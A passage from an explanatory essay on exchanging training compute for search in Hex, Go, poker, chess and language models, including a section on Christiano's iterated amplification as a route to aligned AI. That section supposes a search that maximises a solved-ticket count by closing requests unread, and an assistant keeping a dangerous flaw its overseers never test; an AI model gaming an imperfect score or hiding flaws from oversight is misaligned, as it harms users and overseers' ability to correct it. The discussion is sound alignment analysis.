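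This probability equals the Elo formula's when the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(a/b), so the toy model predicts a gap of 400 points for ten times the compute. Jones measured about 500, or about 600 when he rated every snapshot against a single top player. In the toy model, a player with ten times the compute wins 91% of games, while a 500-point lead implies 95%. Jones suggests that each player might have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and that the player who picks the better strategy wins. But he regards the toy model's resemblance to his results as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

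For the 9 × 9 board, Jones also varied the size of the search tree after training, from 512 nodes down to one, which leaves only the raw network. Larger trees made the same snapshot of the network much stronger. With ten times as much training compute, a network needed about one-fifteenth as much test-time compute to reach the same rating, and this trade-off held until the search was down to a single node.

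To cut test-time compute by a factor of s without losing strength, a developer must multiply training compute by s^(log 10/log 15), or about s^0.85. Replacing a 64-node search with a single node therefore takes 64^0.85, or about 34 times the training compute, and replacing a 512-node search takes about 200 times as much.

### When more training is cheaper

Suppose that training costs T and evaluating one node costs c, both in FLOP. A player that searches 64 nodes uses T + 64cD to make D decisions. A player trained for 34 times as long, which needs only one node, uses 34T + cD. The two totals are equal when 33T = 63cD, so more training is cheaper above

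D = 33T/(63c)

or roughly half of T/c decisions. One of the small networks that sufficed for perfect play on the 9 × 9 board takes about 500,000 FLOP for an evaluation. With a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, the break-even point is about a billion moves.

The number is easier to interpret if we assume that practically all training compute goes into self-play with 64-node searches, much as AlphaGo Zero's went into its searches. Each extra move of self-play then takes 64 evaluations, and each later decision made without search takes 63 fewer. The savings equal the extra training compute after about 34 times as many decisions as the program made moves in its original training. For AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, with 1,600 simulations a move, the same rate implies 530 times the training compute. The program would need to play about 500 billion moves, or more than two billion games, to save as much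 compute as the extra training used.

The calculation assumes that the exchange rate holds down to one node, that a FLOP costs the same in training and in play, and that the network stays the same size. Jones compared networks of many sizes, and if the heavily trained player has a larger network, c rises and it takes more decisions to break even. The calculation also leaves out speed. A program that must answer within milliseconds may need the extra training even if it makes few decisions, while someone who needs a stronger player within hours has no time to train one and can only search for longer.

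For a developer whose product makes enough decisions, Erdil's formula gives a nearly even split between training and inference compute. When ten times the training compute replaces fifteen times the inference compute, training should get 54% of the total.

Jones was surprised that the factors were similar, because he had expected improving play to take much less compute at test time than in training. On reflection, he thinks the relationship arises because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's moves across all the positions that might arise.

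His first intuition was right about absolute amounts. In the example above, the 64-node search adds about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP to one move, while the training that replaces it adds 3.3 × 10¹⁶. The training takes about a billion times as much computation as one search, but it improves every later move as well.

### How far the rate might carry

For any one snapshot, strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew. The curve flattens at the top, so a poorly trained network can't reach perfect play just by searching more, at least within the 512 nodes that Jones tried. More training can't reduce the search any further once it is down to one node. The rate of fifteen to ten applies between these limits.

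Hex on a 9 × 9 board is also a small problem. One graphics card could train a perfect player in under three hours. The network had about 500,000 parameters, compared with about 20 million in a common copy of the Go network. Jones found no sudden jumps in strength, which might have indicated that a model had discovered a key idea, but he notes that this could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

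His numbers still allow a rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero's tournament search. At the Hex rate, replacing its 10,000 to 20,000 simulations would take about 2,500 to 4,500 times the training compute. If ten times the training adds 500 rating points in Go, as it did in Hex, then closing the 2,130-point rating gap would take 18,000 times the training. This second estimate is higher because each tenfold increase in search added more than 500 points in Go on average, while the Hex rate implies about 425. Even at the lowest estimate, DeepMind's 40-day run would take more than 270 years on the same hardware. Both calculations extrapolate from a small game over several powers of ten, and a network of fixed size would probably stop improving long before the end.

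### When search adds little after training

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) found that search mattered much more during training than afterwards in most of the tasks it studied. The researchers trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks: three video games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, and three tasks in which a program controls a simulated body. MuZero uses search to choose its moves during training, to compute the targets from which the network learns, and to choose its moves after training. The researchers switched these uses on and off separately and scored each version on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the full program.

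| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (looking one step ahead for the targets) | 46.7 |
| Learning targets only | 68.5 |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7 |
| Both uses in training | 90.3 |
| Both uses in training, and choosing moves afterwards | 100 |

Search after training added the last ten points. It was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the program must swing up a two-part pendulum, but it helped little in most of the other tasks.

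More search could make the finished program worse. With 625 simulations a move, several times the normal number, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that errors in MuZero's learned model of the game build up in longer searches. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator removed that source of error, but extra search then raised the median by only about two points. Ms. Pacman was an exception. Its score more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the program information that a player doesn't have, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

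One experiment tested whether search could make up for missing training. Agents learned a small version of Pacman on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then played on new ones. Search with the real simulator helped, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but their scores levelled off far below what they would have reached by training on the new kind of maze. The search still depended on the network's policy and value estimates, which were unreliable in unfamiliar mazes.

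I think these results are compatible with Jones's because the two experiments measured different things. Jones compared players at every stage of training, including many for which the network alone was still weak. Hamrick and colleagues gave every version a large, fixed number of training steps, after which the network had already learned much of what it could from search. The experiments also used different scales. A small improvement hardly registers on a scale that runs from a random policy to a very good one, but it can decide most games between two strong opponents. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many standard tasks, perhaps even Sokoban, require little planning. That would explain why the results for Go differ, and it makes me reluctant to apply one task's exchange rate between training and search to another task without measuring it again.

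### Seconds of search in poker

The largest claims for search come from poker. In 2015, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that included Noam Brown, now a researcher at OpenAI, played its program Claudico against four top professionals over 80,000 hands. Brown (2026) reports in *RL for LLMs* that Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is a bet that one player must make at the start of each hand.

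On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Noam Brown recalled that the poker program before Libratus had prepared by playing against itself for months, while the professionals sometimes thought about a single decision for five minutes. That contrast led him to test search. Libratus recomputed its strategy in real time from the middle of each hand to the end, and in 2017 it became the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Two years of other work also separated the programs, so comparing the two matches can't isolate the effect of search.

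In his October 2024 talk *AI Won’t Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, Brown compared the benefit of seconds of search with that of making the model 100,000 times larger. This is his own comparison, and the factor varies between accounts. The hosts' notes to his Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, put the advantage of test-time compute at 1,000 to 10,000 times. For measurements in a medium-sized poker game, his 2026 slides cite *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017).

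Searching is harder in poker than in Go because a player can't see the opponent's cards. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a coin that only the first player sees. That player can sell the coin, which earns 50 cents on heads and loses 50 cents on tails, or let the second player guess. A wrong guess earns the first player a dollar and a correct one costs a dollar. The second player does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time. If the selling prices for heads and tails are swapped, the best strategy is to guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same. The best strategy depends on what the first player could have earned by selling, so a search can't use the current situation alone. The program has to compute a strategy for the whole game in advance, and the search uses values from that strategy.

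To fit that strategy into memory, the program groups similar card situations into buckets and treats all the situations in a bucket alike. More buckets mean a larger model and more training. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses than perfect play would against an opponent who responds to it perfectly. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with and without the most effective kind of search they tried. Both games are shortened versions of Texas hold'em.

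| Game and number of buckets | Precomputed strategy alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Turn hold'em, 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em, 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.2 |
| Turn hold'em, 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |
| Large flop hold'em, 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop hold'em, 2,000 | 165.2 | 37.2 |
| Large flop hold'em, 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |

Using a hundred times as many buckets only halved the loss in turn hold'em, while adding search to the 200-bucket strategy cut it to a sixth. At that rate, matching the 200-bucket strategy with search would take about 180,000 times as many buckets without search, the same order of magnitude as Brown's figure of 100,000.

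The trend can't continue that far, however. The game has about 55 million card situations for each sequence of bets, so 276,000 times as many buckets would give every situation its own. Grouping would then cause no error, but the trend still predicts a loss of more than 100, so the real factor must be smaller. In large flop hold'em, it was under 150, because the 30,000-bucket strategy without search lost less than the 200-bucket strategy with search. A factor of 100,000 is plausible only for a strategy that is very coarse for the size of its game. Strategies for full no-limit hold'em could well be that coarse, since the game has 10¹⁶¹ decision points.

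Search did not always help. A simpler search method, which assumed that the opponent had followed the precomputed strategy until the search began, worked well in most of the tests. But in large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets, it raised the loss from 41 to 397.

With a good search, the precomputed strategy can be very cheap to train. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, cost under $150 to train and ran on 28 processor cores during play, according to Brown's slides. Part of the saving came from looking only a few moves ahead instead of to the end of the hand. But the method relied on the structure of poker, just as AlphaGo's relied on the structure of Go. In a 2023 interview with Imbue, Brown called such methods "always relatively domain specific" and said it was an open question how language models could use extra computation at decision time in a general way.

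## How does the network learn from its own search, and could that loop preserve alignment?

AlphaGo Zero's search usually finds better moves than its network does alone, so DeepMind trained the network to choose those moves without searching. The next search then uses the improved network and finds better moves again. In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar loop for AI systems in general, hoping they would stay aligned as they became more capable.

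### One turn of the loop

AlphaGo Zero's network starts with random parameters. The program plays games against itself, running a search before each move, and converts the number of times the search visited each candidate move into search probabilities, π. A move with N visits gets a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. As τ falls towards zero, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1.

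When a game ends, the program labels each of its positions with the result z, which is 1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost. Training then draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where v and p are the network's value and policy for the position, and the sum runs over all moves a.

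The first term is the squared error of the network's value estimate v. If the network gave a position 0.1 and the player to move won, the term is 0.9², or 0.81. If the player wins 60% of the time in positions of a certain kind, the average error is smallest at v = 0.2, the average result. The second term is smallest when the network's policy p equals the search probabilities π. The third is the sum of the squared parameters times a small constant, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

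In the earlier example with ten simulations, the policy gave the moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search visited them three, seven and zero times. With τ = 1, the target probabilities are 0.3, 0.7 and 0. The second term starts at 1.00 and would fall to 0.61 if the network matched the target exactly. Training therefore raises the probability of B and lowers those of A and C, even though the search never visited C.

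The search computes the target π using the network's own values, so mistakes in those values affect π. The rules of Go determine the other target, z, regardless of what the network predicted.

With a random network, the search can separate good moves from bad only near the end of a game, where simulations reach finished positions. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) built ELF OpenGo, an open copy of AlphaZero, at Facebook AI Research. They expected the program to learn endgames first and openings last, as knowledge spread backwards from the final positions. Openings did lag, partly because of a problem early in the training run, but the program learned the middle game and endgame at almost the same rate.

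Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves in human games. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the program that learned from its own search was beating it within 24 hours.

Both targets matter. Tian and colleagues once accidentally trained a network with the policy term at 1/362 of its proper weight, so it learned mainly from who won. The program reached the level of a good amateur and then hardly improved.

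### When search improves the policy

A policy's average value is Σ p(a) q(a), where p(a) is the probability that the policy plays move a and q(a) is the move's true value. A search improves the policy if the move it chooses is worth at least that much on average.

Searches with few simulations can fail this test. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the policy's expected value is 0.2. A program with time for two simulations tries the two most probable moves, finds that both are worth 0, and plays one of them. The search has lowered the expected value from 0.2 to 0, and training the network on its result would make the network worse too. The random noise that DeepMind added to the priors can lead the search to try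 the third move, but it can also worsen a policy that was already right.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the search approximates. Its visit proportions come close to the probabilities y that maximise

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ Σ p(a) log(p(a)/y(a))

where q(a) is now the search's average value for the move. The first part rewards moves with high values, and the second penalises distance from the policy. The weight λ equals c√N/(k + N) for k legal moves and N simulations, so the policy counts for less as the search gets longer.

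In the ten-simulation example, λ is 0.24 and the exact solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 30%, 64% and 6%. The visit counts gave 30%, 70% and 0%. The two match well except on C. The exact solution never reduces C to zero, because the penalty becomes infinite if y gives zero probability to a move that the policy allows.

With few simulations the match can be much worse. If the values stay constant during the search and each move counts as having one extra visit, the difference for any move is at most (k − 1)/(k + N), where k is the number of moves and N is the number of simulations. Go has up to 362 moves, including the pass, so the limit is 0.18 for 1,600 simulations. For 16 simulations it is 0.96, which is too loose to be useful.

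Danihelka and colleagues fixed the search by choosing at random which moves to try. For each move, the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's probability. Because of this distribution's shape, a move with a probability of 0.2 has the largest total exactly 20% of the time, so playing that move would be the same as drawing from the policy. Instead, the program takes the n moves with the largest totals and evaluates each one. It then adds a bonus to each total, with larger bonuses for moves with higher values, and plays the move that now has the largest total.

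This provably improves the policy. Without the bonus, the program would play a move drawn at random from the policy. The bonus can replace that move only with one of higher value, so the average value can't fall. In the example with three moves, two draws include the good move 49% of the time. With a large bonus, the program's average value is therefore 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the policy and 0 for the search that tried the two most probable moves.

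The training target also changes to give moves that the search didn't try the policy's average value, so training no longer pushes their probabilities towards zero just because the search ran out of time.

On a 9 × 9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full board, with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version was at least as good as MuZero. But the guarantee assumes that the values are correct, so if the value network overrates a move, the same procedure will train the policy to play it.

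### What the network fails to absorb

If the loop fully converged, the network would immediately give the same answer as the search, so searching would no longer change the result. Real programs stop far short of that. AlphaGo Zero, for example, was rated 2,130 points higher with search than without it.

AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned ladders only late in its training, long after it had learned much subtler ideas, although human beginners learn them in their first lessons. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture some stones and the other keeps extending them, often across the whole board. Every move is forced, but a single stone far away can determine whether the capture succeeds.

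Tian and colleagues tested their program on 100 positions with ladders at many stages of training. Its error rate fluctuated, and it was still making mistakes at the end. Searching with 6,400 simulations instead of 1,600 reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them. The researchers suspect that networks of this type are badly suited to ladders and memorise particular cases. The program still played at a superhuman level. An early version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, although its winning chances sometimes dropped suddenly when it had misjudged a ladder.

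The finished program also kept getting stronger with more search. Tian and colleagues had it play against itself, giving one side twice as many simulations, from 800 up to 25,600. The side with more search won 80–90% of games as White and 55–75% as Black, though Black's advantage shrank to almost nothing in the longest searches. The researchers think the difference may be due to the 7.5 points White receives for moving second. In matches between the final program and an early version, doubling the search added about 200 rating points, compared with an average of 150 per doubling calculated earlier for AlphaGo Zero.

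A program can also learn from another program's search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position from ten million human chess games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single processor 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these evaluations. To choose a move, the network runs once for each legal move, about 30 times in all, and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking at positions further ahead.

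The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. The table compares it with other programs using ratings from a separate tournament, which are on a different scale.

| Player | Search beyond the next move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
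| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer is 412 Elo points below the Stockfish setting that it learned from, so it should score about one point in every twelve games against it. Doubling the network from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 Elo points. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would close the gap.

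A better design might close some of the gap. Without search, the value network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, was already stronger than the transformer. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) adapts the transformer architecture to chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the resulting networks play better than their own networks of similar size and need less computation. One of the adapted networks recognised a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold forever, and found the only move that drew. Chess programs can evidently learn a lot of long-term judgment without search.

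Some of the transformer's failures have little to do with distillation, the training of a network to give a slower process's answer directly. The network's input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It also treats all certain wins alike. If a mate in three and a mate in five are both available, it may start on one, switch to the other, and fail to win. To prevent this, the researchers had Stockfish choose among the top moves in completely won positions, so the program used some search in its games on Lichess.

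Its occasional tactical mistakes look more like a real loss from distillation. They may also help explain why its Lichess rating was only 2,299 against other programs, about 600 points lower than against people, since programs may exploit such mistakes more often. But programs also play on in lost positions where people resign, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

### Replacing the tree search

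Christiano set out his proposal in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a day after DeepMind announced the program. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize reward, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that captures everything people care about. AlphaGo Zero's policy instead learned by repeatedly copying the results of a process that improved on it. If someone could find a process that makes a model more capable and keeps it aligned, the same loop could turn a weak aligned model into a strong aligned one.

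He used the term "amplification" for running a model many times, in an organised way, to get better judgments than one run gives. In AlphaGo Zero, the tree search is the amplification. A question-answering system might break a question into parts, answer each with a separate copy of the model, and combine the answers. In both cases, distillation then trains the model to give the result in one run.

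Christiano wrote that tree search wouldn't preserve alignment if it pursued a simple goal in the real world. A reader explained in the comments that tree search maximises whatever score it is given, and that maximising an imperfect score strongly enough leads away from what people wanted.

Suppose a company trains a model to imitate its support staff, then adds a tree search that maximises the number of customer requests marked as solved. The quickest way to raise that number is to close requests without reading them. Hardly any of the staff would do that, so the policy gives the plan a tiny probability, and a short search never tries it. A longer search tries it, finds that it scores best, and recommends it. In the formula from Grill and colleagues, the policy's weight in a long search is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of simulations, so a hundred times as much search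 reduces it to about a tenth. This weakens the influence of any good sense that is in the policy but missing from the score.

Christiano suggested that "thinking longer" might work better if the model is close enough to aligned at the start. A model that is trying to help may become both more capable and more helpful if it has more time to consider how.

He wrote that AlphaGo Zero's amplification includes "using a rollout to see who wins", but this is a mistake. The search plays no games to the end, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) state in *AlphaGo Zero*. He may have been thinking of the self-play games, whose winners train the value network. The mistake doesn't affect the proposal, but without rollouts, real results enter the loop mainly in the later training on finished games.

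### One question, two rounds

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the scheme precisely. Amp(M) is a person who answers a question with access to the model M. Training makes M imitate Amp(M). The person then uses the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the question is whether a medical trial shows that a new drug works better than an old one. In this invented trial, 100 patients started on each drug. According to the trial report, 68% of patients on the new drug reached the target blood pressure, compared with 61% on the old one. The first model, M₀, imitates a person who has one minute to answer and can look up simple facts.

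In the first round, the person asks M₀ three questions and learns that the results were 68% and 61%, that patients were assigned to the drugs at random, and that twelve patients dropped out of the new drug's group and two out of the other. The person combines these facts and answers that the new drug looks better, but that the dropouts might explain the difference. M₀ alone would probably have given only the percentages. Training on many such questions and answers produces M₁, which can give an answer of this quality in one step.

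In the second round, the person works on the same question with M₁'s help and can ask it something harder, such as whether the dropouts explain the difference. Answering that takes several steps, which M₁ learned from people working with M₀. M₁ finds that 60 patients in each group reached the target. The report had divided by the 88 and 98 patients who finished, but 100 started in each group, so the success rate was 60% on both drugs. The person concludes that the trial doesn't show an advantage, and training on answers like this one produces M₂.

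If each person asks three questions, an answer in the second round depends on 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 small pieces of work. After ten rounds the number would be 88,573, but the distilled model would still produce its answer in one step.

People couldn't do all of this work themselves. If a person took ten minutes over each example, a million examples would take about 83 working years, and AlphaGo Zero learned from nearly a billion searches. The 2020 overview notes that Amp(M) doesn't always need a real person, so a model could imitate the person's part too. Its mistakes would then also enter the training data.

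Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) ran the first experiments in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Their models learned complex behaviour in algorithmic environments by combining the answers to easier subproblems, without any external reward. This is good evidence that models can learn from the loop. It is much weaker evidence about alignment, because questions about what someone should do, unlike algorithmic problems, often have no definite answer and don't split cleanly into parts.

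### Who decides which answer was right?

A game of Go has a winner, so if the value network rates a lost position as good, the program will steer towards such positions, lose, and learn from the losses. An answer to a hard question has no such result to learn from, so if the person and the model's copies all share a mistake, training will reproduce it.

Commenters on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* raised this problem, and one person conceded in reply that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable. Another commenter suggested that amplification is grounded too, because the smallest questions eventually go to a person with no model to consult. That ties the process to human judgment, but only for questions a person can judge alone.

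Even in Go, the rules don't always decide the result of a training game, because a program can resign based on its own estimate of who will win. Early in one training run, Tian and colleagues' network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the training games became less varied. This loop could have reinforced itself, but their software counteracted it by selecting equal numbers of games won by Black and by White. They also kept wrong resignations to about 5%, which was possible because the rules still determine who would have won. A developer who trains on human judgments has no equally easy way to find out how many of them were wrong.

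Errors could build up quickly. Suppose an answer depends on three others, each of which is wrong 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. If the person adds no mistakes and catches none, the combined answer is wrong 14% of the time. If the second round relies on answers of that quality, the error rate rises to 37%.

The person could instead put each question to three copies of the model and take the majority answer. If the copies made independent mistakes, the error rate would fall to 2.2% in the first round and 0.4% in the second. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, just as averaging over rotated Go boards removes only errors that depend on orientation. Whether amplification corrects or multiplies errors depends mostly on whether the person can find checks that fail in different ways.

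### What distillation may lose

The arithmetic above assumes perfect copying. A real network only approximates its target, and one commenter on Christiano's post considered safe distillation the hardest part of the proposal. Training makes the network match the amplified answers on typical examples but doesn't guarantee anything about rare ones, where a misaligned action might do the most damage. The training method also matters, because if the amplified system scores the model's answers instead of demonstrating better ones, the model learns to get high scores, which brings back the problem of an imperfect reward.

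AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, argued that distillation doesn't have to be perfect. An aligned but weak Go program tries to win and fails, while a capable but misaligned one is good at steering games towards positions that its value network rates highly, whether or not they win. In AlphaGo Zero's training, search improves both capability and alignment, since it also exposes errors in the value network's ratings, and distillation loses a little of both. The loop works because search adds more than distillation removes. For a general AI system, a person overseeing the amplification step would have to make sure its gains also outweigh the losses from distillation.

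In the majority-vote example, if distillation adds two percentage points of error in every round, the error rate falls from 5% and settles at about 2.6%. If it adds four points, the error rate rises in every round and passes 50% in the ninth. The threshold lies between those two values, and a loop just below it would look much like one just above it for the first few rounds. This example models wrong answers, and misalignment need not behave the same way.

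AlexMennen adds a condition that is stricter than a favourable balance. Each amplification step must correct any alignment problems caused by the distillation before it. This could be hard to satisfy. ELF OpenGo's loop made the program superhuman overall, and every lost game contained information about its mistakes, but it still had a simple weakness with ladders after 20 million games. An assistant might likewise become more helpful on average in every round but keep a dangerous flaw that its overseers never notice, particularly if the flaw shows only in situations they don't test.

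Known methods for making distillation safer include training on deliberately difficult cases, inspecting the network's internal workings, and proving limits on its behaviour. The commenter who considered safe distillation the hardest part doubted that a developer could rely on such methods and still compete. Trustworthy distillation has to exclude some networks and training methods, and the best system that remains will probably be weaker than the best one overall.

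The commenter gave a 5% chance that OpenAI could use this method to build an aligned system with general human-level abilities in at most twice the time it would need if it ignored safety. The chance rose to 30% for ten times as long and 60% for a hundred times. These estimates cover a narrow version of the proposal, in which distillation consists only of supervised learning and whatever makes it safe. Christiano was much more hopeful. In 2017 he saw a chance of perhaps 50% that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless systems that match the best ones trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

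Neither figure is based on measurement. A finished model would cost no more to run than any other network of its size, so the extra cost would come from training, and nobody knew how many rounds of it a useful system would need. The commenter concluded that amplification would probably need government support to restrain developers who skip the safety work. Another participant doubted that research would settle the question in time. Slow progress on a safe method could mean that safe and competitive AI is too hard, but it could also mean that the method is wrong or the attempt too early, and people who started out optimistic can keep believing one of those two explanations.

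## Does the exchange hold for language models that reason before answering?

By 2023, several methods let language models use extra computation at decision time. Much as in AlphaGo, one component proposes candidates and another judges them. The language model always proposes the candidates, and the methods differ mainly in what judges them.

### What takes the place of the policy and the value

A language model is already a policy, since it gives every possible next token a probability, as AlphaGo's network does for every move. But it has no built-in value, which for text would be an estimate of how likely an unfinished answer is to turn out right.

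| Method | What proposes (policy) | What judges (value) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer chain of thought | The model, writing one long text | The model's own checks within that text |
| Majority vote | The model, answering n times | Agreement among the answers |
| Best-of-n | The model, answering n times | A verifier that scores each finished answer |
| Tree search over steps | The model, suggesting several next steps | A verifier that scores unfinished solutions |
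| Several agents | Copies of the model | Other copies, which criticise or score the proposals |

Suppose a model answers a competition question four times and gives 12, 12, 15 and 18. A majority vote returns 12. A verifier, here a second model trained to estimate whether an answer is correct, scores them 0.4, 0.35, 0.7 and 0.2, so best-of-n returns 15. A weighted vote adds up the scores of identical answers and returns 12, which totals 0.75 against 0.7 for 15.

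A verifier can also be an ordinary program. Software tests check code, and Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, checks every step. These programs score an answer the way the rules of Go score a finished game. A trained verifier, like a value network, can be wrong.

Tree search needs a way to evaluate unfinished solutions. A model that does this is called a process reward model, and it is the closest counterpart to AlphaGo's value network. In *EXACT*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a tree search for programs that carry out tasks on websites, using GPT-4o as both policy and value model. To evaluate a page, one copy of GPT-4o generated arguments that the situation was promising, another generated arguments that it wasn't, and a third produced the final estimate. On a benchmark of 910 web tasks, the search beat the previous best method by 6% to 30% in relative terms.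 The researchers ran the websites on their own machines, whereas a search on the real web couldn't undo an action such as placing an order.

Generating 64 answers of 1,000 tokens each takes as many forward passes as generating one text of 64,000 tokens. A model can generate the separate answers in parallel, in the time it takes to generate one, but no answer can build on reasoning from another.

### What 250 tries are worth

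If a model solves a problem in one try out of a hundred and the tries are independent, 250 tries have a 92% chance of producing at least one correct answer, because the chance that they all fail is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8%. If the model succeeds only once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one correct answer falls to 22%.

Someone still has to find the correct answer among the 250, of which only 2.5 are right on average. A majority vote fails if any single wrong answer appears more often than the right one. If a checker passes every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, it accepts about 2.5 of each, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. For nine in ten accepted answers to be correct, the checker can pass only about one wrong answer in a thousand.

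Extra tries directly improve results when a program can check the answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model 250 tries at each software problem in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one try and 56% with 250, while the best system limited to one try solved 43%. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every try, it would have solved more than 99% of them within 30 tries. It must have had almost no chance on many of the problems, and more tries help little with those.

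This is why an average success rate can't go into the formula. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 1% to 2% had succeeded. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success on every problem, 250 attempts per problem would solve nearly all of them. If AI systems always solved the same 1% of problems and never the rest, 250 attempts would solve no more than one would. The successes clustered around easier problems, which suggests that the second case is closer to the truth.

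GPT-5 reached such a ceiling on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. After 32 runs, Epoch AI concluded in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that another 100 would not solve many more problems. Even with other models' runs included, it expected a limit below 70% of the problems. Newer models have gone well past that limit.

### Exchange rates before reasoning models

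Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 how much training such methods could replace. For most language tasks, they expected that using 10 to 100 times as much computation per answer would cut training computation by a factor of about ten. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts, 100 to 1,000 times as much per answer would cut it by a factor of about 100. If answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, 100,000 to a million times as much per answer would cut it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

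Using a million times as much computation per answer can reduce the total computation needed if the model answers few questions. The example model from earlier took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 2 × 10¹⁴ for a short answer. A developer who trains with a thousandth of the computation and uses a million times as much per answer needs 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for each one. The computation saved in training is enough for about 30,000 answers. A company with millions of users would therefore need far more computation in total, while a laboratory with a few hundred important problems would need less.

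The evidence for the largest factors was thin and came mainly from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. Those factors apply when the system can submit all its attempts. Villalobos and Atkinson reached them by extending their curve to twice the range of the data, and had low confidence in the extrapolation. When AlphaCode had to pick ten attempts to submit, accuracy levelled off, and 28 times as much inference compute made up for only a tenfold reduction in training compute. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping even without a limit on submissions.

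They gave no exchange rate for chain of thought. At the time, a prompt either asked a model to reason step by step or it didn't, so they couldn't vary the length of the reasoning.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a small language model that made many attempts with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. They used Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems and tested two ways of using the extra computation. The first was search guided by a process reward model, which they trained by having the language model complete partial solutions many times and recording how often it reached the right answer. The second was revision, in which a version of the model trained on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one repeatedly tried to improve its own attempts. About 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next step of revision,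 so they used a vote or a verifier to choose among all the versions.

No method was best in every case. Beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial solutions at each step, did best with few attempts but was often worse than best-of-n with many. The method closest to AlphaGo's search, which also looked a few steps ahead, generally did worst for the same computation, probably because it exploited errors in the reward model. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty and chose the best method for each level. This matched ordinary best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation.

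To compare the two models fairly, they gave both the same total budget. Suppose the small model has N parameters, the large one has M times as many, and both train on D tokens. If users need G tokens of answers, the large model uses M(6ND + 2NG) FLOP. The small model, generating k times as many tokens, uses 6ND + 2NGk. The totals are equal when

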